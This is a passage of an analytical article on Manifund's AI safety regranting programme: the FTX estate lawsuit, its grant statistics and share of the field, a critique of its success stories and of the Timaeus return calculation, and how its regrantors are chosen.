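A lawsuit could cost more than that. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund granted $500,000 for a programme in which successful Manifold traders chose charities to support. FTX went bankrupt later that year, and its estate is now trying to recover money from both Manifold Markets and Manifold for Charity. Piancey (2026) reports in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* that the estate is demanding at least $1,508,000. Chen said that most of the grant had gone to charities, that Manifund had offered to return the rest, and that he was considering a large personal donation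 to help settle the case. The outcome matters to donors because their balances legally belong to the charity, although money assigned to particular purposes may be better protected than unrestricted funds.

Manifund hired Ellison while the lawsuit was still open. She had been chief executive of Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading firm, and had served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. She began a work trial in July 2026 and became a full-time employee in August, using the pseudonym Carol until Chen announced her identity on September 11. She built the reconciliation tool and works on the site, operations and customer support. Chen pointed donors to Manifund's public finances and a record of Ellison's code changes, but neither Chen nor Ellison said in the announcement whether she could authorise payments.

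The Centre for Effective Altruism responded by refusing Manifund a platform at its programmes, including recruiting booths at its events. The centre's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, said Manifund hadn't earned the community's trust (Toon, 2026, *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*). Chen, who had already conceded that the hire might be "lights out for Manifund", called the centre's actions "entirely reasonable".

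## How the system affects which AI safety projects get funded

By July 2026 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. Manifund counts 146 of those grants in its 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and used about $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. In 2023 Chen worried that regrantors were spending too slowly, but that no longer seems to be a problem.

The mean grant in the 2025 cycle was about $13,600, but the median was about $6,500 because a few large grants raised the mean. The eight largest projects received $1.1 million, or 56% of the money, and $365,000 of that went to Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. The other 114 grants averaged about $7,600. They included $502 to help a researcher travel from China to a conference and $600 for someone to present a poster in Tokyo.

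The typical grant is small, but most of the money goes to a few fairly large projects. A single regrantor can also change the totals a lot. Kidd made 38 of the grants, worth about $215,000, while Becker made 11 worth about $350,000. Nanda gave the most, about $450,000, and 44% of that went to Forethought in a single grant.

### Manifund's share of the field

The 2025 figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's main funders, add up to about $566 million, with some double counting. Manifund gave about $5.9 million of that, or roughly 1%, through regrantors and ordinary donors. Its share is probably shrinking, since the same funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026 and Manifund expects to move only $8 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of that $1.85 billion forecast. Its staff expect around $1 billion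 for AI from their main funding partner alone, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of grants that it launched in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* gives the total at launch as $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants. By November the total was $3.5 billion, so all regranting to date comes to about 0.15% of the recorded money. Manifund warns that the totals for funders that don't report their giving are staff guesses, which makes that percentage approximate, and that AI assigns most of the cause labels, sometimes wrongly.

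Manifund looks much bigger by number of projects:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Number funded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 grants | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | 88 grants | $390,000 |
| Manifund | $5.9 million | 144 projects | $41,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | 20 grants | $58,000 |

The last row matters most for independent researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the main alternatives to Manifund for small grants, made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, many of them to individuals, and then nearly stopped. Manifund was making small grants when this happened.

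### Small early grants to people without a charity

Rob Long is probably the best example of what a small grant can do. In October 2023 he was an expert on AI consciousness with ideas for experiments at AI labs, but he wasn't sure whether to ask the labs for a desk and access to their models. Becker found this "preposterous" and paid $7,200 for five weeks of his time, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Manifund (2026) tells this story in its appeal for new regranting money. It also tells the story of Joseph Bloom, who got $25,000 for six months of independent interpretability research and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

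Neither man needed his own charity to receive the money. A large funder might have liked both projects but found them too small to process. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, rarely considers grants under $200,000.

Grants of $10,000 or less made up three-quarters of Manifund's grants in the 2025 cycle but only about 27% of the money. Manifund also now competes with BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation and had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. BlueDot decides on its smaller grants in five days on average. Someone who needs a plane ticket or a month of computing can now apply there instead, so Manifund's small grants probably make less difference than they did in 2025.

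### Unknown applicants and invited ones

Anyone can post a proposal, so Manifund should help funders find people they have never met. Its favourite example is Neuronpedia, a game in which players guessed what individual neurons in a small language model respond to. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the game and posted it on Manifund in 2023, and Chen gave him $2,500.

Manifund now says that Neuronpedia "started as a $2500 Manifund proposal", which is a little misleading. Lin had a working demo before he asked for funding, and Chen paid the $2,500 as a retroactive grant for work already done. Chen estimated that the same work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. He trusted his own judgment of the website and of Lin as a developer, but said he had little idea whether the game would help AI safety, and asked a more technical regrantor for an opinion. Anton Makiievskyi,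 another commenter, enjoyed the game but couldn't see the point of naming neurons.

That doubt was reasonable. Lin dropped the game, and in Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* he asked for $250,000 to build a research tool instead. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret, and Lin wanted to host them for other researchers. By February 2024 he had used up his grants and was covering the costs himself. The Long-Term Future Fund later funded the project, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since used the tool. Chen called it one of his most prescient grants. He did spot a good developer early, but soon after Chen's $2,500, Lin also won a grant from Emergent Ventures, another funding programme, which cut the amount he still needed by $25,000. Manifund omits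 that grant from its list of the project's later funders.

Forethought, by contrast, had raised $5.2 million in twelve months by the time it applied to Manifund at Nanda's invitation, and both Longview and Coefficient Giving had recommended it to donors. Manifund (2025) advised regrantors to favour grants that are "local, small & fast", and warned that an organisation that has raised $1 million or more should already be known to large funders. Forethought became the cycle's largest project even though it had raised five times that amount.

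The grant may still have been a good one. Ethan Perez, a regrantor who works at Anthropic, said Forethought had opened up research areas he hadn't considered, and Alexandra Bates thought it was at least somewhat short of money. Manifund also tells regrantors not to apply its advice too strictly, because large funders sometimes avoid good projects for reputational reasons. Mangla said something similar about Lightcone, which she thought had trouble raising money from the usual sources. But Forethought had the large funders' endorsement, so the grant is weak evidence that regrantors find projects others miss.

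Its page also shows that a regrantor has sometimes more or less decided to fund a project before the proposal appears on Manifund, and the page is mainly for completing the paperwork. When Lin's new group, Decode Research, later posted a request for money to pay for computing, Nanda commented that he had suggested the request and expected to fund at least part of it. Chen noticed that the write-up was sparse but didn't mind, given the team's record. An unknown applicant with the same write-up would probably have had a harder time getting funded.

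The odds of getting a project funded on Manifund are difficult to estimate, because the site's public totals leave out proposals that failed. The closest figures come from the $1 million round that grantmaking.ai ran through Manifund in the summer of 2026. It drew 581 applications and funded 33, about one in eighteen. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so most of the endorsed projects got nothing from the round. The odds may be better elsewhere on Manifund, since an advertised round attracts more applicants than the site gets in an ordinary week.

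### Later money from larger funders

Besides Long and Lin, Manifund points to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. ChinaTalk ran part-time on $35,000 a year when Becker and Hubinger gave it about $38,000. It now has five full-time staff and funders including Coefficient Giving. Becker had explained that philanthropists were wary of anything to do with China, which is a specific reason to think other funders had missed it.

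Apollo Research is a weaker example of Manifund affecting which projects get funded. Three regrantors gave it $335,000 in 2023, but it had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund concedes that this earlier funding makes the story less exciting.

The account of Leech's survey of AI safety research has also become more favorable over time. In 2026 Manifund wrote that its publicity led Coefficient Giving "to fund the rest", but according to Richardson, the foundation's $5,000 was less than half of the $12,000 that came from other donors. He also said that the finished survey got about half as many upvotes as the previous edition, that Nanda was less enthusiastic about the grant than he was, and that Leech never produced the planned version for policymakers.

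Manifund chose its success stories after asking an AI model, Claude, to rank past regrants with hindsight. Such a list can show that some early grants preceded large ones, but not how often that happens or how many of the applicants regrantors turned down did just as well.

### Did one grant repay everything?

Manifund's boldest claim is about Timaeus. Manifund asked what the regrantors' money would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup and they had bought shares in it. The calculation goes like this:

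1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from regrantors and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
2. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, an AI safety organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.
3. Manifund credits 20% of that grant, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
4. $32 million divided by $599,700 is about 53.
5. $143,000 multiplied by 53 is about $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had spent on regranting to date.

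The 20% credit assigned to Timaeus is a guess, which Manifund presents as cautious. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, so one could argue for 50%, which would make the stake worth about $19 million. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the stake is worth less than all the regranting.

Manifund also states that it treats all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes Timaeus sold the same fraction of its "impact equity" every year. If the fraction is constant, the amount raised is proportional to the value of the whole organisation, so Manifund can measure growth by dividing one year's fundraising by another's. But selling new shares every year also dilutes early investors, and Manifund doesn't adjust for that. If Timaeus sold a fraction *f* in each of the three later years, the regrantors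 would keep only (1 − *f*)³ of their original share. Their stake would be worth about $5.5 million at 10% a year, which is enough to cover the regranting budget, but $3.9 million at 20%, which is less than the budget.

A bigger problem is that the sum measures fundraising. Coefficient Giving's $160 million reflects what it expects Resolution to do, and most of the work it pays for hasn't happened yet. If the foundation has overpaid, the overpayment makes Timaeus look like a better investment. The field also has far more money than it used to, so part of the 53-fold growth may just reflect richer funders.

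Nobody owns the $7.6 million, so regrantors can't sell a share in Timaeus and put the proceeds into the next project. Manifund acknowledges this when it imagines what they might have done in a market for impact. Commenters on the post suggested a more practical version, in which a large funder that backs a project pays back whoever funded it first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses something like this, with around 40 people who can approve fast grants. Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round, reimburses its early grantors from the first money that the next round gives the same project. One commenter pointed out that small funders currently have reason to avoid projects that Coefficient Giving is likely to support, but repayment would make those projects the safest ones to fund early.

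If one grant really had repaid the whole budget, the programme would have come out ahead even if everything else failed. Venture investors also rely on a few big wins, so pointing to one success in hindsight is a reasonable way to defend past spending. It is much weaker evidence that the next $5 million will do as well, since a single win could be luck.

The calculation leaves out what would have happened without the grant. A shareholder earns the same return whether or not the company needed the money, but a donor should care about the difference the money made, which for Timaeus may have been only a start several months earlier. Manifund argues that months are valuable, citing a forecast called AI 2040 in which the leading AI company has only a three-month lead when it fully automates its own research. That is a better argument for the grant than the 53-fold return, though its value is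 much harder to quantify.

### Who gets a budget

Regrantors fund projects they come across, so Manifund's choice of regrantors affects which projects get funded. In a comment on the 2023 launch post, Gideon objected that regrantors who move in the same circles will find the same projects, which defeats much of the purpose. He saw no regrantors from Africa or Latin America and very few from Asia. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded. He thought the group should have varied knowledge and approaches to the problem, and that it mostly did.

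He answered the complaint about passports better than the one about networks, which Weinberg accepted. She said people without good connections in the San Francisco Bay Area found it much harder to get money. She was also disappointed that the first cohort had hardly anyone from Britain, which she put down to Manifund being based in San Francisco.

The complaint about Weinberg's budget also raised the question of who had chosen the regrantors. According to Manifund, the anonymous donor nominated those with $400,000, while staff chose those with $50,000, including themselves, and told the donor beforehand. Some commenters thought $10,000 would be plenty for testing the site. Chen answered that $10,000 might pay for one grant, and Weinberg said the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account. Two of Manifund's best-known successes drew on these staff budgets. Chen backed Neuronpedia, and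 Weinberg added to Hubinger's grant to Timaeus. The staff's grants were no worse than other people's, though that doesn't settle whether staff should choose themselves.

By 2025 Manifund had written criteria for choosing regrantors. It wanted people with good taste in people and projects, at least five hours a month to spare, and contacts in places or subjects that other regrantors didn't cover. It mostly avoided people who already had easy access to a funder's money. The first ten regrantors that year still came largely from well-known AI safety groups and AI companies.

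Manifund published a wish list of 34 potential regrantors for 2026. Manifund (2026) admits that it needs more variety, and the category for people with "interesting networks" has only one name, a college student on leave to work at an AI safety organisation. Another category consists of founders whom Manifund funded early, including Hoogland and Long. These founders can recognise promising beginners, but a programme that turns its grantees into grantmakers will tend to stay within its original network. The grants have been more geographically spread than the regrantors, with money going to a research group in Sydney, travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference and a new organisation in Germany.

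Manifund's main argument for using part-time regrantors is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. A newcomer personally knows of a few excellent opportunities, while the professional has already funded the obvious ones. This argument seems plausible for small budgets, but it gets weaker as a regrantor's budget grows. Manifund hoped to start proven regrantors with $200,000 each in 2026 if it could raise $5 million.

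### Self-funded regrantors and shared applications

Manifund intends self-funded regranting mainly for AI company employees. Many of its best regrantors worked at these companies and had good judgment but no spare money, and some are now rich.

The pilot was a microgrant programme by Leo Gao, a friend of Chen's. Gao asked for help with the logistics and launched the programme the same day he sent round a plan. He wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over, and had no patience for academic grant-writing. By the time Manifund advertised the programme, he had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety. A foundation would probably not have moved that fast. But this way of funding will also give wealth, and the interests of people who hold shares in AI companies, more influence over what gets money. The Astralis Foundation, another funder in the field,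 accepts no donations from major AI companies or their employees.

Shared applications may matter more to someone posting a proposal. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes applicants giving the same answers on five slightly different forms, while outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to survive the quarter. Applicants can now import a Manifund proposal into grantmaking.ai with one click, and Lightcone Commons imports applications from both Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Lightcone Commons expected to give about $45 million in its first round, more than five times what Manifund expects to move in all of 2026. A proposal that attracts no offers on Manifund could still reach much larger funders.

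Using one application form saves applicants time, but the form may reach some of the same people through different funders. Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch were the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai, and Richard Ngo, who gave Apart Research $100,000 as a regrantor, also evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons. Applicants therefore get fewer independent judgments than there are funders.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that the field's biggest donors, including Jaan Tallinn of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Dustin Moskovitz of Coefficient Giving, have much of their wealth in AI, as AI company employees do. Another commenter wondered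 whether a crash would matter much, because safety funding might be worth less if AI had stalled. If the funding did still matter, small projects that depend on Manifund would have few other sources of funding, because self-funded regrantors from the labs would run short at the same time as the large foundations.
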